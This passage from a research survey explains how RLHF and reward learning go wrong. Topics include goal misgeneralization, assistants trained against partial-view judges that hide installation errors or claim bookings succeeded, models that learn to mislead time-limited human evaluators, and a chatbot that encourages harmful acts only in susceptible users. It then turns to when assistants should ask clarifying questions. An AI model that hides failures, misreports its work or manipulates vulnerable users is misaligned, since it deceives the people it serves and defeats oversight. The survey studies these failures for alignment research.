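The reward model was wrong in those experiments, but a policy can also learn to rely on a cue when its reward is correct on every training example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal.

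Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

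Such an agent can often get the coin without seeking it, so its success rate is easy to misread. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The small difference may come from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

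Armstrong and colleagues also report a remedy in which an algorithm generates two candidate goals from unlabelled test levels and a person picks the right one. With that one answer, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to a company that employs some of the researchers, so others can't easily check the result.

Varying the training levels is a simpler remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed the moved coin far less often, and more variation helped further. But a little variation was not enough in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. They varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

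Rare exceptions may fail to correct a policy because they barely affect its average reward, as in the earlier example with one medicated user in 1,000. In the grid-world experiments of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, training on levels selected for high regret was more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but it still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

It is also hard to tell exactly which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall.

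### Did the training specify the goal?

Arguably, the CoinRun agent made no mistake. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so the developers never specified which goal they wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues accept that their CoinRun and maze rewards are underspecified in this way. No learning algorithm could be guaranteed to choose the coin without some built-in tendency to do so.

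The objection is right about a coin that never moves, but the same failure also occurs when the training data distinguish the goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. A shield gave no points, but it destroyed the next monster that hit the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

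In training, the agent received points for eating apples and never for collecting shields, so the information needed to tell the goals apart was available. But in short episodes, collecting too many shields lowered the score only slightly. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered enough situations without monsters to learn the right behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a game that rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

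The objection also has limited practical force, because developers could specify the goal completely only by anticipating every cue that might stand in for it and including examples in which following the cue and pursuing the goal lead to different responses. A developer who never thought of healthy users asking about a relative's tablets would have no reason to add such examples to the training data.

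### Evidence from language models

Stating the goal in words doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables, and an instruction to answer once all the values were known. When given 6 + 2, Gopher first output the question "What's 6?" even though the expression had no unknown variables.

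More recently, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) reproduced the CoinRun design with language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. In one training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could get the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. A control set had the same questions with the options shuffled.

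On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 67% after control training and 26%, roughly chance, after training in which the correct answer was always at A. After the always-A training, it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 82% after control training and 31% after always-A training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy, but the Llama result shows that size alone doesn't protect a model. In the first stage of training, the models gave only a letter, without working, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

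Like the CoinRun agent, some models kept a skill that their final choices no longer reflected. They worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. A search of the working for the correct number found this in 19% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, compared with none after control training. When a language model judged the working instead, the figures were 66% and 6%. The two methods give different rates, but both show a large increase over control training.

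The tendency to choose option A also carried over to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after control training. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when the same text was option B. They tested only one prompt, but swapping the options shows that position determined the choice.

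The researchers then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped contradicting its own working on the mathematics test. But two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how readily the largest current systems would learn such a shortcut.

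For reward models, recent work mostly targets cues in the answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, such as length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data. A language model names the qualities that should matter for a question, and the method creates pairs of answers that differ in one of them. It also creates pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. The method doesn't require a list of misleading cues in advance, and it improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

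Rewritten answers can teach a reward model that length is irrelevant, but they can't show what a medicated user would have preferred. To separate the effect of taking medication from the effect of mentioning tablets, developers need judgements from medicated users who don't mention tablets and from unmedicated users who do.

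## What happens when the human judge cannot see what matters?

Choosing comparisons carefully helps only if the people judging them know what happened. An assistant that searches the web or runs commands in the background often has much more information than the user who rates it, as did the software assistant that learned to hide error messages.

### Training on how good behaviour looks

Lang and colleagues model this mathematically. Let $h$ be the full history of what the assistant did and what resulted, and let $G(h)$ be its true value. The judge sees only an observation $o(h)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(h' \mid o(h))$ about which history $h'$ produced it. To the judge, the history appears to be worth

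$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B\big(h' \mid o(h)\big)\, G(h').$$

The judge compares logs by these apparent values and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Standard reward modelling assumes that the judge saw everything relevant to each choice. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. The resulting policy maximises its average apparent value, $V_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of its average true value, $V(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

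The judge can err in either direction:

$$E^+(h) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^-(h) = \max\big(0,\, G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big).$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. A bar over either one denotes its average over the histories that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures relative to the truly best policy, $\pi^*$:

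- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than $\pi^*$, and the judge overestimates it more ($V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > V_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$ and $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$).
- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than $\pi^*$, but the judge underestimates it less ($V(\pi) < V(\pi^*)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$).

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two failures. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

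Their main theorem assumes that each history always produces the same log. Suppose training selects a policy that looks optimal but isn't, while $\pi^*$ is optimal but doesn't look it. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof follows from the definitions, which imply

$$V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = V(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The selected policy has a higher $V_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $V$ than $\pi^*$, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be higher. This requires more overestimation ($\bar E^+$), which amounts to deceptive inflation, or less underestimation ($\bar E^-$), which amounts to overjustification.

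The theorem doesn't bound how much value is lost, and an error by the judge doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues give examples in which the judge overestimates the best policy, and others in which training selects a suboptimal policy that the judge underestimates.

### A failure the judge cannot see

In their first example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second package. From this point on, success is worth 10, failure −5 and stopping 0. The assistant can also attempt the installation while keeping any error out of the log. A hidden failure is worth $-(5 + r)$, where $r$ is the extra harm to a user who would have wanted to know about it.

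The log of a hidden failure is the same as the log of an assistant that stopped. When the judge sees such a log, they believe with probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ that it conceals a failure, so it appears to be worth $-p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. A visible failure appears to be worth −5. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is about 83%. The table compares the assistant's options in two cases. In case 1, the installation succeeds half the time and the judge's suspicion is 50%. In case 2, it succeeds 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%.

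| Assistant's choice | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 2 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.9 |

In case 1, the assistant should install the package and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the judge. Training selects the policy that hides them, and the judge overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, a failure called deceptive inflation. If the judge's suspicion rose above 83%, training would select the best policy.

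Making the judge more suspicious doesn't help in case 2, where the installation will probably fail and the assistant should stop. A very suspicious judge rates stopping very low because the log might conceal a failure, so training selects the policy that attempts the installation and shows the errors. This is overjustification, because the policy loses 3.5 on average but proves that the assistant hid nothing. With a less suspicious judge, training would select the policy that attempts the installation and hides the errors. Stopping doesn't look best at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

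### Needless detail for a sceptical judge

In the second example, the assistant has installed Python and can add the NumPy package. The installation again succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, failure −1 and stopping 0. Errors always appear in the log, but a success appears only if the assistant turns on detailed logging. Detailed logging produces a long output, which reduces the value to the user by 1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the judge believes with probability $p_{\text{default}}$ that the assistant installed it successfully.

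| Assistant's choice | True value | Apparent value, 90% trust | Apparent value, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the judge is trusting, the assistant learns to do nothing and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. By the definitions, this is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. If the judge is sceptical, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log, which is overjustification. The behaviour changes when trust reaches 30%, where stopping and producing the detailed log both appear to be worth 1.5. Training never selects the quiet installation, although it is the best choice, because a quiet success looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse.

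Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training policies on the choices of simulated judges, keeping the chance of success at 50% and varying the judge's beliefs and the penalties. In the first example, behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, it matched the predictions except in four cases, where the policy used detailed logging although the theory predicted it would stop. The simulated judges followed the assumed model exactly, so the match confirms the calculations but isn't evidence about how people judge.

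It is debatable whether a policy that hides errors is deceiving anyone. Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs, with or without intent, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model's preference for false statements does not by itself establish deceit, because the preference may have nothing to do with any benefit from misleading someone. Suppose a model falsely denies insider trading. It would be evidence of deceit if the model favoured this lie when it protects real gains, but did not also favour falsely confessing to a trade it never made.

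The software assistant passes a similar test, since training produces hidden errors when the judge's beliefs make hiding them more rewarding, and visible errors otherwise. However, Lang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each level of the judge's suspicion, so the comparison shows that training selects for policies that mislead the judge, but not that any single policy represents the judge's beliefs.

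### Giving the learner the judge's beliefs

The standard reward model goes wrong partly because it assumes that the judge saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learner could infer if it knew the judge's belief for every possible log. They prove that unlimited choices would determine the true value function $G$ up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity,

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

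Here $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix of the judge's beliefs, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ converts rewards for individual states into values for whole histories. The ambiguity contains every change to $G$ that can result from changing the state rewards and that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every log. Such a change does not affect the judge's choices.

In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error hiding is on or off. If the judge considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other would not change any of the judge's choices. The learner could therefore assign an extremely high value to success with error hiding on, and a policy trained on those values would hide its errors.

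The second example avoids this ambiguity. The only outcomes the judge confuses are a quiet success and stopping. Comparisons between unambiguous logs already determine the value of stopping, so the learner can work out the value of a quiet success from how the judge rates the ambiguous log.

Lang and colleagues tested a learner that takes the judge's beliefs into account on the four settings in the two tables above. The learner found the optimal policy in three, and the standard method found it in none. The learner failed in case 1 of the first example, where the ambiguity led it to keep hiding errors. The ambiguity was also present in case 2, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore guarantees only the two NumPy results.

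These results assume that the learner knows the judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. The size of the errors in the inferred values also depends on the beliefs themselves. In the NumPy example, a judge with 10% trust gives the ambiguous log an apparent value of 0.5, so the learner should infer that a quiet success is worth $0.5/0.1 = 5$. If it wrongly assumes 5% trust, it infers 10. If the judge has 90% trust and the learner assumes 85%, it infers $4.5/0.85 \approx 5.3$.

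Real judges also fit the model poorly, because their beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a complex system. Taking beliefs into account can do harm when more than one value function still fits the feedback. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, some value functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than the standard method does.

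*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses part of this problem by modelling the judge's beliefs about features of the assistant's behaviour rather than about complete histories. This also covers judges who see everything but can't work out which features are present. To keep the theory simple, the paper assumes the learner knows exactly how the judge values every observation.

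Other proposals try to give the judge more information. *RLHS* (2025) simulates what happens after an interaction so that the judge can give feedback with hindsight, which should help if the simulated outcome reveals what the judge missed. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones. They also suggest letting the judge question the policy about what happened, but the problem of getting reliable answers from a model is unsolved.

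### Language models that mislead evaluators

The study that Lang and colleagues consider closest to their own used real people as judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes language models more correct or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading comprehension:** a fine-tuned Llama 2 model (7B) answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers each had three minutes per question to judge whether the answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model with a general reward model and, separately, with one made for this task.
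- **Programming:** a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model (7B) wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one. In training, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The true measure was whether it passed all of them, about 34 on average.

Limited time restricts what the judge can see, as the incomplete log does in Lang and colleagues' model, because a judge with three minutes can't check every claim against a long passage. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements on 250 questions per task changed after RLHF.

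| Training | Answers approved | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't become careless either. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

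After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the models trained on the flawed reward.

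### A failed replication

The reading results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. They scored only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer.

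This matters for the comparison with Lang and colleagues, whose policy has all the information that the judge lacks, whereas here the policy usually couldn't have found the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly.

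But the run with cut passages doesn't support all of Chandna and colleagues' conclusions. In the original setup, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. This pattern did not return when they removed the information again, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have played a part, although they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information in their summary. They also reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

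A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. The second argument is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer.

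The programming result is less affected. About 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. No one in this exchange reran the experiment with the flaws corrected.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that evaluators gave the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But on a test set called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

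### Different treatment for susceptible users

A model that can tell which users are easy to mislead can mislead only those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama 3 Instruct (8B) on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

One of their four environments closely resembles the software example. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. In training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the failed attempt or to talk the user out of the trip.

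In another environment, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, meaning that they rated encouragement highly. The chatbot received a description of each user, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not require descriptions that implied gullibility.

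These users could read everything the chatbot wrote, so no event was hidden from them, but their ratings left out the later harm. The chatbot's behaviour is a form of personalisation that earns the highest possible reward from both groups. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are less exposed to such targeting because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

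Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. If a chatbot behaves badly only towards 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests may contain no such users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for flattery and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved benchmark scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some environments. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

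The study's main weakness is that it had no real users, and its simulated users gave the ratings that the researchers expected to cause problems. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but they also date from 2024. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind this study, accept that training on user feedback has since led deployed systems to mislead people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, but the paper doesn't identify what caused the flattery.

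## When should a system ask about the context, and do language models ask?

Many of the failures described so far come from a system guessing something it could have found out. The medication assistant could ask users whether they take other medicines. But a question takes up the user's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify that time.

### What an answer is worth

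If the assistant asks and every answer is correct, its average value rises from 1.5, the value of warning everyone, to the oracle's 2.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself reduces average value by less than 0.7, which is also the unavoidable regret.

Now suppose answers are right 90% of the time in both groups, perhaps because some users forget what they take. Of all users, 27% take medication and say "yes", 7% don't take it but say "yes", 3% take it but say "no", and 63% don't take it and say "no". The probability that the user takes medication is therefore $0.27/0.34 \approx 79\%$ after a "yes" and $0.03/0.66 \approx 5\%$ after a "no". The assistant should warn when this probability exceeds 1/6, so it should warn after a "yes" but not after a "no". Its expected payoff before subtracting the penalty for asking is $0.27 \times 5 + 0.63 \times 1 = 1.98$, and the largest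 penalty at which asking is still worthwhile falls to 0.48.

An assistant that follows answers with reliability $\rho$ earns $2.2\rho$. If $\rho$ is below about 68%, this is less than 1.5, so the assistant should warn the user whatever the answer is, and the question is worthless. In general, the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a, z) \mid o\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a, z)\big],$$

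where $o$ is the answer. A question has no value if the same action is best after every possible answer.

The value of asking also depends on what the assistant already knows. In the earlier case, 80% of medicated users and 10% of the others mention tablets. A perfect answer is worth 0.23 for users who mention tablets and 0.43 for those who don't, because a wrong guess about the second group can mean a missed warning. If asking lowers the score by 0.3, the assistant should ask only the users who don't mention tablets. It then averages 1.92, compared with 1.90 from asking everyone and 1.83 from asking nobody.

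*Value of Information* (2026) applies this calculation, which it credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), to language models. For each of several hypotheses about what the user wants, a language model simulates how such a user would answer. The system then picks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares the best of several sampled questions with the best of several sampled actions. Both methods rely on a language model's predictions about users, so a bad prediction can lead the system to ask a pointless question or none at all.

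### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. At each step $t$, the person chooses an action $a^H_t$ knowing the state $s_t$ and the context $z$. The assistant chooses $a^R_t$ knowing only the state and what has happened so far. Together they try to maximise

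$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; z)\Big].$$

The assistant doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask. Suppose the household robot that hands out tablets can act now, ask the person or wait an hour. During that hour it would see 80% of medicated people take their medicine, and 10% of the others take vitamins that look the same. Watching for this is as informative as hearing a remark about tablets, so waiting raises the expected value to 1.83 before penalties. The table shows the value of each choice after penalties, assuming that answers are always correct.

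| Cost of asking | Cost of waiting | Act now | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.73 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.63 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.43 | Act |

In RLHF, by contrast, developers fix the reward model before they train the policy. The pooled reward model scores the plain answer higher for everyone, whatever the user says, so asking a question has only a downside. Correcting the averages to 0.7 and 1.5 would make the policy warn everyone, but asking still wouldn't help. An assistance game keeps a separate value for each context, so the user's answer to a question can change the decision. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF usually rewards single replies, which discourages questions.

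They also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's true goal rather than their feedback. In training, this requires a measure of success that doesn't rely on the person's judgement, which is available in a simulator but usually not for a deployed chatbot.

These games are hard to solve. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's behaviour follows a fixed rule, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts without seeing the full state. Large POMDPs are impractical to solve exactly, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals.

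### A building game with a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test in a version of the video game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct change to the grid earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

The assistant was first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a simulated builder. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to avoid placing any and did almost nothing. Even with extra rewards for correct blocks, it built only about 7% of the house.

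The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts the plan, the person's next action and future reward, and generates candidate actions for the assistant. A search then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. With this method, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated builder needed 158 building actions instead of 200. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

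Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistance-game assistant with one trained to imitate people, first by predicting a builder's actions and then by learning from recordings of an expert helper. These steps resemble the stages of language model training before RLHF. They did not test RLHF because a single small action, such as a step to the left, is difficult to judge, so their results don't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

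In a study, real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With it, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Some were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections, such as by removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two wrong ones.

The main objection is that an assistance game needs a good model of the person. Suppose the medication assistant treats every answer as correct when only 60% are. It earns $2.2 \times 0.6 = 1.32$ by following the answers, less than the 1.5 it would earn without asking. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) similarly found, in simulated choice problems, that an assistant could leave a person worse off than no assistant if it ignored that the person was still learning which options were good. *Learning to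 Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slightly wrong reward functions can cause serious harm. It proposes that an assistant instead increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much their actions can influence what happens.

Laidlaw and colleagues reply that a fairly good model of human behaviour can be enough, and they compared eight. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. A model that imitated recorded players predicted their actions well but finished only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions almost as well and finished 75%. An assistant trained with this combined model helped real people, although the recordings covered only 18 sessions with five players.

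But people building a house from a visible plan are unusually predictable. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the user's task was completed, but did not test this.

### Do language models ask?

Most tests of whether language models ask questions give a simulated user some information that is missing from the request. A low score can have several causes. One medication assistant might never ask, another might ask where the user keeps the tablets, and a third might ask about other medicines and then ignore the answer. If all three warn everyone, they all score 1.5 before any penalty for asking. Telling them apart requires a record of the questions and a version of the test that gives the system the missing information at the start.

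*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind, asked models to arrange trips for simulated users with hidden preferences about flights, hotels, restaurants and other parts of the trip. The user reveals a preference indirectly, either when the model asks about a relevant part of the trip or unprompted after several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention keeping a tightly packed schedule. For each part of the trip, the best option scores 1, another suitable option 0.8 and anything else 0.

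When models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences, 26% by asking and another 8% because the user volunteered them. When models could list several options and receive credit for the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. A high score in that version therefore doesn't show that a model found out what the user wanted.

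These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also rarely ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed either the user's goal alone or the goal and some of the details. A simulated user had the full request and revealed a missing piece only when the model asked about it. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

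The test counts asking as correct for every vague request, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do, so not asking in these cases isn't always a mistake. In one example, the user wants help to "work on this article" in five bullet points about its economic implications. A summary is a sensible guess, and the user can easily correct it if it's wrong.

Agents that carry out long tasks also vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran each of three models 100 times on workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the runs with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some earlier steps may have been wasted.

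In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users, who left out requirements most often on information tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, but no other model exceeded 5%.

Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask them almost indiscriminately. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B such an instruction, it asked questions in response to about 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but also to about 43% of complete requests, where it had nothing to find out. They then trained the model on a graph of possible conversations, rewarding each question for the information it recovered immediately and for the quality of the answers it could lead to. The trained model asked questions in response to about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of complete ones. Zhang and colleagues warn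 that their simulated user was cooperative and had fixed preferences, so the gains are probably an upper limit. *AcCoRD* (2026) evaluates agents with users whose preferences change.

### Which questions do they ask?

When models do ask, they often choose poor questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. In addition, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task.

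Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative evidence in *From Questions to Decisions*, because they calculated how much each missing fact mattered. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The missing information is mostly practical facts, although some of it changes what the plan should optimise. The model receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator knows the rest. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" doesn't help.

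A plan's loss, $\ell$, is 0 if the plan is optimal and 1 if it can't be carried out or costs at least twice as much as the best plan. To measure how much a fact matters, Tang and colleagues use

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\big\{\ell_0(x), \ell_1(x)\big\},$$

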